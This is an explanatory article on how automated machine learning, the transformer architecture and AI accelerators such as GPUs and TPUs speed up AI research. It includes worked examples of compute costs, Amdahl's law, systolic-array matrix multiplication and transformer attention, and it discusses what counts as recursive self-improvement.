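# How automated machine learning, the transformer and AI chips speed up AI research

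## What does it mean for a part of AI to speed up AI research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks such as recognising images, translating text and writing programs. Most current systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In a process called training, a computer gradually adjusts the parameters using a large collection of examples.

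Some products of AI and computing research have made further AI research faster. Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that makes model design choices that people would otherwise make by trial and error. The transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017, is the neural network architecture, or layout, that most large language models now use. Accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do neural network arithmetic much faster than a general-purpose processor. These inventions help in different ways, which are easiest to see in the daily work of an AI researcher.

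### How AI research works

David Owen of the research group Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). They described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. One had spent at least a month on variants of "sparse attention", a form of the operation a transformer uses to relate the words of a text to one another that takes less computation. A project like that starts with an idea about which connections in the network are unnecessary. The researcher writes the code, then trains one model with the change and a second, the baseline, that is otherwise the same.

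Throughout training, the computer calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and adjusts each parameter slightly to lower it. If the new model ends with a lower loss than the baseline, or a better score on a test, the idea goes on to a larger trial. If not, the researcher has to work out whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug, which can take a while. One of Owen's interviewees pointed out that some methods never worked on small models but do work on very large ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm really improved a model among the field's practical bottlenecks.

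This loop uses researchers' time, compute and data. Thinking of hypotheses seems to take little time. Owen's interviewees spent far more on writing and debugging code, even the senior ones who also had plans and teams to manage. Language models have taken over much of the coding at leading laboratories since those interviews in 2024, so the balance has surely shifted. Epoch AI's more recent *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, including ones as small as watching a training run for signs of trouble. It rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5, based on its authors' own judgement. The length of the list matters for any claim about speed, because a tool that does one of these tasks leaves dozens of others unchanged.

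Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn FLOP into money like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

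A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for most training. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million. Chips twice as fast at the same hourly price would halve the cost.

However, most of the money goes on runs the public never hears about. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but at each company the other research cost at least three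 times as much as the final runs, which suggests that cheaper compute mainly lets companies run more experiments.

Data means the examples a model learns from and the test questions used to check whether it has learned. AI researchers who spoke to the research organisation Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named real-world data collection as a potential bottleneck, along with compute for large experiments and the time experiments take to run.

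### Doing the work, cheapening it, or building the successor

AutoML saves time by doing a research task. Before training starts, someone has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not change, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). A person might try twenty combinations over two weeks. An AutoML program picks a combination, trains a model, reads the score and picks again, all unattended. People still decide which settings the program can change and which score it uses. Because the program has to train many models to find a good one, a laboratory often uses more compute to save researchers' time.

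An accelerator makes each experiment finish sooner or cost less, but it plays no part in choosing or judging experiments. A better architecture has much the same effect. If a transformer reaches a given loss with a fraction of the compute that an older network needs, researchers can run more experiments, or larger ones, on the same budget.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better hardware multiplies the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year, and that better algorithms, including architectures, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. They estimate that investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". Without investment, which reflects higher spending rather than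 technical progress, the factor is 4.5. All of these figures are uncertain.

A language model can also help to make its own successor. It can write training code and kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. It can even work on chip design. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a small version of this work, which the company uses to test each new release of its model Claude. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing it. People set the goal and the correctness checks in advance. If improvements like these go into training the next Claude, the current one has helped to build it.

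The transformer first made experiments more productive, and it later became the basis of the language models that carry out experiments.

### Which of these counts as self-improvement?

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument about self-improving machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage, in which Good also said that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

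*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop in Good's argument can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents and computers, as long as the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. The argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reading the result. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that such a loop exists.

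*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a practical test for the strict sense, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces its next improvement. Ordinary AutoML fails this test because a program that tunes an image classifier improves the classifier but not itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of most current research agents, whose products become more efficient while their research process stays the same. A language model that improves its successor's training can pass, as long as the successor takes over that job and does it better.

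Anthropic uses a stricter standard, reserving the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. It wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet".

A chip that people designed is not self-improvement on any of these definitions, however much it speeds up research. Engineers do design each generation of chips on computers built from the last one, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that this feedback has little effect. He imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998, or receiving sealed ones from 2018, and guessed that the pace of chip progress would hardly change, with a doubling every seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed, every faster chip would speed up the designers,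 and the effect would be far larger.

One commenter replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought a cluster of old machines could, and neither side gave figures from inside Intel. They reasonably disagreed about how strongly better computers feed back into chip design. A human-made chip can be part of a feedback loop, in which a product of research speeds up later research, but people still make the improvements in that loop.

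### The documented cases

In 2022, Thomas Woodside began collecting real examples of AI speeding up AI progress. His first list, *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, had seven, including programs that learned games by playing against themselves, a system that cut the cost of cooling data centres, and neural networks that helped design GPUs. Woodside wrote that recursive self-improvement was "already here", but acknowledged that every example relied on people to make it work.

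The list grew into *Examples of AI Improving AI* (2023), a public table hosted by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It had 39 entries when Woodside last updated it, in October 2023. In one, GPT-4 searches for neural network architectures. In another, a language model writes and filters training examples, and the examples that pass are used to train a stronger language model. Woodside warns that the table is not exhaustive. It also doesn't list how much time or compute each method saved, so it is evidence that AI was helping in many places, but not that it was helping a lot.

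Few of the cases would meet the strict test. In one, a language model criticises and revises its own answers, which improves the answers but doesn't change the model. A case from DeepMind comes closer. A model generates data, a new version of the model is trained on that data, and the cycle repeats.

The literature is now too large to track in a table kept by hand. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026. They sorted the papers by what the system improves and how much people stay involved. Nearly all describe what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside measure, typically with people auditing the outcome. Systems that also rewrite their own standard of success, with no human check, are rare. Chen and colleagues found the papers using search terms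 and concede that some are off topic. They also note that they can see work inside leading laboratories, where one would expect the most advanced cases, only if the laboratories publish it.

### Amdahl's law

A tool that does its own task very well may speed up the whole project only a little. The engineer Eric Drexler writes in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that relaxing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, and computer science has a formula for the size of that change.

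The idea goes back to Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, who was arguing against computers with many processors working side by side. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary jobs were for data "housekeeping", which had to be done in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. The whole job could therefore run at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors shared the rest.

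Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The usual formula, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to people working with AI agents, is

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

where p is the share of the original time that the improved step took, N is how many times faster that step has become, and S is the speed-up of the whole. Take a project of 100 days, 20 of which go on writing code. A tool makes the coding instantaneous. The other 80 days remain, so the project is 100/80, or 1.25, times as fast. A tool that made the coding merely ten times as fast would already have given 1.22.

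The same calculation applies to the other inventions. If training runs take up half of a project's calendar time, a chip ten times as fast makes the project about 1.8 times as fast. One of Owen's interviewees thought a model able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their working time. Even if the model did that work instantly, that person's projects would go at most 2.5 times as fast.

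The shares of time used in this calculation change once a tool arrives, and a step that used to be minor can come to take up most of the time. Anthropic reports that as Claude produced more code, human review of the code became a new bottleneck. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work, but researchers with faster tools tend to attempt more. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl based on the principle that extra capacity can go into doing more in the same time. A laboratory whose experiments become ten times cheaper may well run ten times as many, and learn more in a year even though no single project ends much sooner. How much more it learns depends on whether anyone has time to follow up the results. Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

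## How did specialised chips make AI experiments cheaper and faster?

### Why neural networks suit parallel chips

Neural networks do most of their calculation by multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer stores its parameters, or weights, in a matrix. It calculates each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding the results. The outputs of a layer do not depend on one another, so thousands of simple arithmetic units can calculate them at the same time. A general-purpose processor (CPU) is poorly suited to this work because it has a small number of powerful cores and uses much of its area for circuits that help it run unpredictable programs quickly.

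The arithmetic units also need a steady supply of numbers from memory. When a chip multiplies two n-by-n matrices, the answer has n² entries, and each entry takes n multiplications and about n additions. The chip therefore does about 2n³ operations on 3n² numbers, counting both inputs and the answer, which is an average of 2n/3 operations per number. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a vector, a single column of numbers, takes only about 2n² operations on slightly more than n² numbers, or about two operations per number regardless of the matrix's size.

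The difference is very large on a real chip. The current GPU from NVIDIA, called Rubin, can do up to 17.5 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which take up one byte each. Its memory supplies 19.2 trillion bytes a second, so the chip has time for about 910 operations per byte. If n is 10,000 and each number crosses between memory and chip once, the two jobs compare like this:

| | Matrix × vector | Matrix × matrix |
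|---|---|---|
| Operations | 200 million | 2 trillion |
| Numbers moved | 100 million | 300 million |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.01 microseconds | 114 microseconds |
| Time for the memory | 5.2 microseconds | 15.6 microseconds |

The chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a job takes. The second job requires 10,000 times as much arithmetic but takes only about 22 times as long. During the first job, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

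Researchers avoid the slow single-vector case by processing many examples together in a batch. Each example is a vector, and a batch of vectors side by side forms a matrix, so the chip can use every weight it fetches for the whole batch. Batching suits training because all the examples are available in advance. Writing a single chatbot reply, one word at a time, is much closer to the single-vector case.

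### From graphics cards to the first TPU

Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw video-game scenes, which requires running the same arithmetic on many pixels. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained neural networks on an NVIDIA graphics card with 240 small cores. Their main obstacle was moving data. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds in total, but only 0.5% of that was arithmetic and the rest was copying numbers between the computer's main memory and the card's. So they kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large chunks.

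Training on the graphics card was 12 to 72 times as fast as on a dual-core CPU, with the biggest gains for the biggest networks. For a network with 45 million parameters, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. Training time for a four-layer network with 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to about a day. Other researchers' networks of this type had roughly 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters at the time, and Raina and colleagues attributed their small size partly to slow training.

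Three years later, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Training on more than a million images took five to six days on two graphics cards (GPUs) with 3 GB of memory each. The right class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 18.9% of the test images, a considerably lower error rate than that of earlier systems. The network's size was limited mainly by the GPUs' memory and by how long the researchers were willing to wait. They expected that faster GPUs alone would improve the results.

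Google began designing its own chip to handle expected demand for voice search, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks. It designed, built and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months. This first version could only do inference, which means running an already trained network, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

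### How the first TPU multiplies matrices

The chip's main component is a systolic array, a grid of identical cells that pass numbers to their neighbours on each clock tick. Each cell can do one multiplication and one addition per tick. For example, suppose a two-by-two grid holds the weights 2 and 4 in its left column and 1 and 6 in its right column, and the inputs are 3 and 5. The answers should be 3×2 + 5×4 = 26 and 3×1 + 5×6 = 33.

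1. Before the calculation starts, the weights move in from the top and each cell keeps one.
2. On the first tick, the 3 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 2. The cell passes the result, 6, down and the 3 to the right.
3. On the second tick, the 5 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 4, adds the 6 from above and sends out 26. Meanwhile the top-right cell multiplies the 3 by 1 and passes the result down.
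4. On the third tick, the 5 reaches the bottom-right cell, which multiplies it by 6, adds the 3 from above and sends out 33.

The next pair of inputs can follow one tick behind the first, so once the grid is full, every cell works on every tick. The TPU's grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, so the chip reads each input once and uses it 256 times as it travels across a row. This saves a lot of energy, because reading from a large on-chip memory uses much more energy than doing arithmetic. A second set of weights loads while the first is in use, so the grid doesn't have to stop between sets.

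The peak speed follows from the size of the grid. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, each doing two operations per tick, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

Most of Google's networks ran far below that peak. The TPU's memory supplied only 34 billion bytes a second, so the chip had to use each weight it fetched in about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps to keep the grid busy. One image network used each weight 2,888 times and reached 86 trillion operations a second. A network in which every input of a layer feeds every output used each weight 200 times and reached 12.3 trillion. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads one item at a time, used each weight 64 times and reached 3.7 trillion. When Jouppi and colleagues modelled possible improvements, quadrupling the memory's speed tripled the average network's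 speed, while quadrupling the clock speed made little difference.

The TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU that Google was using at the time, and it did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. These figures are less relevant to research than they seem, because Google's services had to answer within milliseconds, while training has no such deadline. In one test, a limit of about 7 milliseconds held the GPU to 37% of its best throughput. The comparison also left out some newer NVIDIA chips because their memory lacked the error protection that Google required.

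### What later chips added

GPU makers adopted the matrix unit too. NVIDIA calls its version a tensor core. Its Rubin GPU peaks at 130 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion in TF32, a shortened 32-bit format that the tensor cores use.

Shorter numbers raise the speed further. Rubin does 4 quadrillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion with 8 bits and 35 quadrillion with 4 bits. One reason is that shorter numbers need smaller circuits. Jouppi and colleagues report that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of 16-bit floating-point multiplication. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and are quicker to fetch. But they are rounded more coarsely, since a 4-bit number can have only 16 different values. Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that halving the number of bits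 usually doubles a chip's speed, but it thinks most of the easy gains have been used up, because there is little room to go below 4 bits.

Faster arithmetic needs faster memory, so modern accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Rubin's memory is more than 500 times as fast as the first TPU's, and its 8-bit arithmetic is about 190 times as fast. High-bandwidth memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip, and in late 2025 its supply was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the industry could make.

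The largest models do not fit on one chip, and even a smaller model trains faster if many chips share the work. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* described how researchers could get more computing power by connecting many machines or by using GPUs that each do more arithmetic. Today's systems do both. Commonly, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The chips must combine their adjustments to the model before the next step, so slow links leave them idle. Each Rubin chip is linked to the others in its rack at 3 trillion bytes a second, about a sixth of the speed of its own memory.

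In April 2026 Google split its eighth TPU generation into two designs (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). The TPU 8t is for large-scale training. The TPU 8i is for serving users and for the later stages of training, in which a model generates a lot of text.

| | NVIDIA Rubin | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 35 quadrillion | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
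| High-bandwidth memory | 288 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed (trillion bytes per second) | 19.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Chips in one tightly linked group | 72 | 9,600 | up to 1,152 |

Google's chips are individually slower, but the 8t's groups are far larger. According to Tom's Hardware, the 8t's memory is 11.5% slower than its predecessor Ironwood's, apparently because Google chose an older type of memory to keep costs down. The links between 8i chips have a new layout. In the older layout, a message between the two most distant chips in a 1,024-chip grid makes 16 hops, and the new one cuts that to seven.

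Google says the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times as much training performance per dollar as Ironwood, and up to twice as much performance per watt. NVIDIA projects that Rubin can train a very large model with a quarter as many GPUs as the previous generation, Blackwell. These figures are the manufacturers' own best cases. In November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more Google systems. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8tx as a chip for secure and confidential inference and the 8i Max as one for very long inputs.

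### Better chips, more chips and more money

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every two and a half years.

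This measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. But it relies on specification sheets, and real programs can run much slower. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, which makes those chips look like better value compared with NVIDIA's.

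The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved by roughly 30% to 40% a year. Epoch AI gives a rate of about 40%, but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out at 29%. The lower figure better fits its example of NVIDIA's B200 chip, from 2024, which does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020.

The growth in total compute also depends on how much companies spend. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 24 kinds of chip separates the two:

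| Growth factor | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips, after inflation | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Total performance sold | 3.8 | 3.1 |

In 2024 most of the growth came from spending, but in 2025 better chips contributed slightly more than spending did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* includes a broader series that counts only 8-bit operations and runs into 2026. It shows the compute sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

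Google is shipping more TPUs, and the average chip is more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 units. Their combined computing power doubled, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of one H100, NVIDIA's leading GPU of 2023. Average computing power per chip therefore rose by about 20%.

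Higher spending has contributed more than cheaper compute to the growth of the largest training runs. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year, so the amount of compute a dollar buys has grown only about 1.4-fold a year. The spending shows no sign of stopping. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, alongside revenue of $16.3 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

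### What researchers do with the extra compute

If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, a laboratory can run about three experiments next year for what two cost today. Experiments can also finish sooner. By the same measure, NVIDIA's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, at 5.5 times the price. A job that took 200 days on the P100 would take about one day on the GB300, if the program used both chips equally well. A shorter wait matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because a researcher can't run those experiments side by side. Cutting the wait from three weeks to a day can raise the number of results a researcher gets in a year from about 17 to hundreds.

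Cheaper compute also allows larger experiments, which can now be as big as the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. A laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could carry out dozens of runs on that scale at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The result of an experiment can depend on its scale. Raina and colleagues cited a method of learning from images that developed a highly selective response, "end-stopping", in a large model but not in a small one. They also noted that in language modelling, simple methods had beaten more sophisticated ones only because researchers could train the simple ones on far more text. A researcher limited to small tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases. Better chips don't remove this problem, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than performance per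 dollar. Even a rich laboratory can still only rarely test an idea at full scale.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The best public evidence on how a laboratory splits its compute is about OpenAI, and much of it comes from press reports. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. According to the reports behind Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference, which mostly means serving users. On those figures, research and training took nearly three-quarters of the total. In 2025 the split was roughly even.

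OpenAI's researchers still had more computing power to work with, because the company's capacity grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. Even half of the new total was more than twice the old total. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are about 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic, but both are uncertain. Its best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

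Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and training spending in 2024, and the compute left for experiments may have grown since. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5 while the industry kept building data centres, which left more compute available relative to the size of a training run.

Final runs account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, however, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Jobs fail, researchers stop to debug and machines sit idle between runs. Suppose that OpenAI's chips reached 35% of their peak speed in final runs and 15% in everything else, the two ends of the range that Epoch AI assumes for most training. The final runs would then account for about 20% of the arithmetic, compared with 10% of the spending.

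## How does the transformer work, and why did it replace recurrent networks?

### Reading one word at a time

Accelerators are at their best when multiplying large matrices. The networks that led language research before 2017 could not take full advantage of this, because they were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory of everything read so far, and updates it at each step:

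state after word t = f(word t, state after word t − 1)

An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. A computer can process many sentences in parallel, but because each state depends on the one before, it can't start on the fiftieth word of a sentence until it has finished the first forty-nine.

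In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le ran into this limit when they trained a four-layer LSTM to translate English into French. One GPU handled about 1,700 words a second, which was too slow. They gave each layer its own GPU and used four more GPUs to calculate the output words. The eight GPUs handled 6,300 words a second, less than four times the speed of one GPU, and training still took about ten days.

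*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a larger LSTM system that also put its layers on separate GPUs. A layer could start on the first word while the layer below processed the second. This worked only if the layers ran in the same direction, so Google's engineers let only one of the eight layers for the source sentence work in both directions. Even so, training a basic English–French model took about six days on 96 GPUs.

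Slow training held back research. Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, noted that translation models took days to weeks of GPU time to train, which made a thorough hyperparameter search impractical. Their several hundred runs used more than 250,000 GPU-hours.

Recurrent networks also lose information about distant words, because every new word changes a state of fixed size. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) measured this by deleting or shuffling earlier text and checking how much worse a trained LSTM predicted the next word. On average, the LSTM used about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier text. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference, so the network retained only the rough topic of that text. The training sets were small, at 2.1 million tokens or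 fewer, but changing the size of the model did not change how far back it used text.

### Attention before the transformer

Early neural translation systems had two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence, and a decoder wrote the translation starting from the encoder's final state. That state had a fixed size, so a 50-word sentence had to fit into the same number of values as a five-word sentence.

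Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that encoding the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector was a bottleneck. They instead kept the encoder's state at every source word. Before the decoder wrote each new word, a small neural network scored every source word for relevance, and the decoder received an average of the states weighted by those scores. This method is called attention. When their system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave most weight to "Area" first, then to "Economic", then to "European".

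Adding attention raised the score on English–French translation from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The system without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the one with attention held steady even at 50 words or more.

Besides attention, another remedy was to feed in the English words in reverse order. This alone raised the score of Sutskever and colleagues' LSTM from 25.9 to 30.6, and the LSTM then coped well with long sentences. They could not fully explain the gain, but reversal puts the first English words close to the first French ones, which suggests that distance between related words was a serious problem.

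Bahdanau and colleagues still used recurrent networks to read and write text, so even with attention, their model had to process words one at a time. At Google, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed dropping recurrence and relying on self-attention, in which the words of a sequence attend to one another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the resulting model, the transformer, for translation.

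### Inside one layer

A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, which in the 2017 base model had 512 numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors, first using attention to move information between tokens and then using a feed-forward network to process each token separately.

For attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices. This produces a query, a key and a value. To find out how relevant one token is to another, the layer takes the dot product of the second token's query and the first token's key, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The values hold the information to pass on. With one row per token in the matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

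Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides by the total.

This example uses the sentence "Mary hurt herself" and made-up numbers. The query for "herself" is (2, 0, 1, 1). Each key has four entries, so √d is 2.

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
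|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 10) |

The output for "herself" is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (10, 10) = (7.6, 3.3). Most of the weight is on "Mary", so the vector for "herself" now contains information about who got hurt. The computer calculates the outputs for the other two words at the same time, since QKᵀ is a three-by-three table with a score for every pair of words.

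Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. With the 64-entry keys of the 2017 model, scores would typically differ from zero by about 8. A score of 8 gets roughly 3,000 times the weight of a score of 0, so nearly all the weight would fall on one word and the model would learn very slowly. The division reduces the score of 8 to 1, which gets only about 2.7 times the weight of a score of 0.

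The base model runs eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side in every layer. Each head has its own matrices and can pick up a different relationship. In one trained model, two heads appeared to link "its" to the noun it referred to. The translation score was 0.9 BLEU lower with one head than with the best number of heads, and slightly lower with 32 heads than with eight.

The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another matrix. The feed-forward network then expands each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. Attention and the feed-forward network each have a residual connection, which adds the input to the output, so each part only has to learn a change to the vector. The layer then rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range.

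None of the steps so far depends on word order. Reordering the example to "Herself hurt Mary" would give each word exactly the same output. Vaswani and colleagues therefore add a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector at the start, with a different pattern for every position. Letting the model learn its own position patterns worked almost equally well.

A model that learns to write also needs a mask, because it must not use the word it has to predict. The mask sets the score for every later word to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. When the model processes "hurt", "herself" gets no weight, and "Mary" and "hurt" share all of it. Because the full text is already known during training, the mask lets the model predict every word of a sentence in parallel. It still writes new text one token at a time.

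The 2017 model stacked six encoder layers and six decoder layers. The decoder layers had an additional attention step, which took its queries from the translation and its keys and values from the source sentence. This step served the same purpose as Bahdanau and colleagues' original attention.

### Why the transformer trains faster

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with recurrence for a sequence of n tokens, each a vector of d numbers:

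| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must happen in order | grows with n | fixed |
| Operations | grows with n × d² | grows with n² × d |
| Longest path between two words | grows with n | fixed |

The last row shows why a transformer handles distant words better. A recurrent network can lose information from the first word over the 49 updates it takes to reach the fiftieth, while attention connects the two words directly.

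At the same width, an encoder layer of the transformer does about one and a half times as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer, although the middle row can be misread as showing that it does a tenth as much. For 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, n × d² is about 13 million and n² × d is only 1.3 million, but n² × d leaves out the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and the whole feed-forward network. An LSTM layer multiplies each token by eight d-by-d matrices, which takes about 105 million multiplications for the sentence. An encoder layer uses the equivalent of twelve such matrices plus attention itself, which takes about 160 million.

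The transformer trains faster because it can do its arithmetic in a few large matrix multiplications. Google's LSTM system trained on 128 sentence pairs at a time, so at each step through the sentences it could apply its weights to at most 128 words. A training batch for the transformer had about 25,000 source tokens, or about 3,000 per GPU if split evenly among eight GPUs. Each GPU can multiply all its tokens by a layer's weight matrix together, so it uses each weight thousands of times per fetch from memory.

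Attention takes much more computation as texts get longer, because it compares every token with every other one. A text of 1,000 tokens needs a million attention weights per head in each layer, and a text of 10,000 tokens needs 100 million. At the base model's width, attention is a small part of the computation for ordinary sentences but the largest part for very long texts. Vaswani and colleagues suggested letting each token attend only to its neighbours. The computation for attention then grows in proportion to length, but information from distant words again has to pass through several layers.

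### The 2017 translation experiments

Vaswani and colleagues trained their transformer models on two public datasets, one with 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and the other with 36 million English–French pairs. On one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs, the base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours to train, and the big model, with 213 million, took three and a half days.

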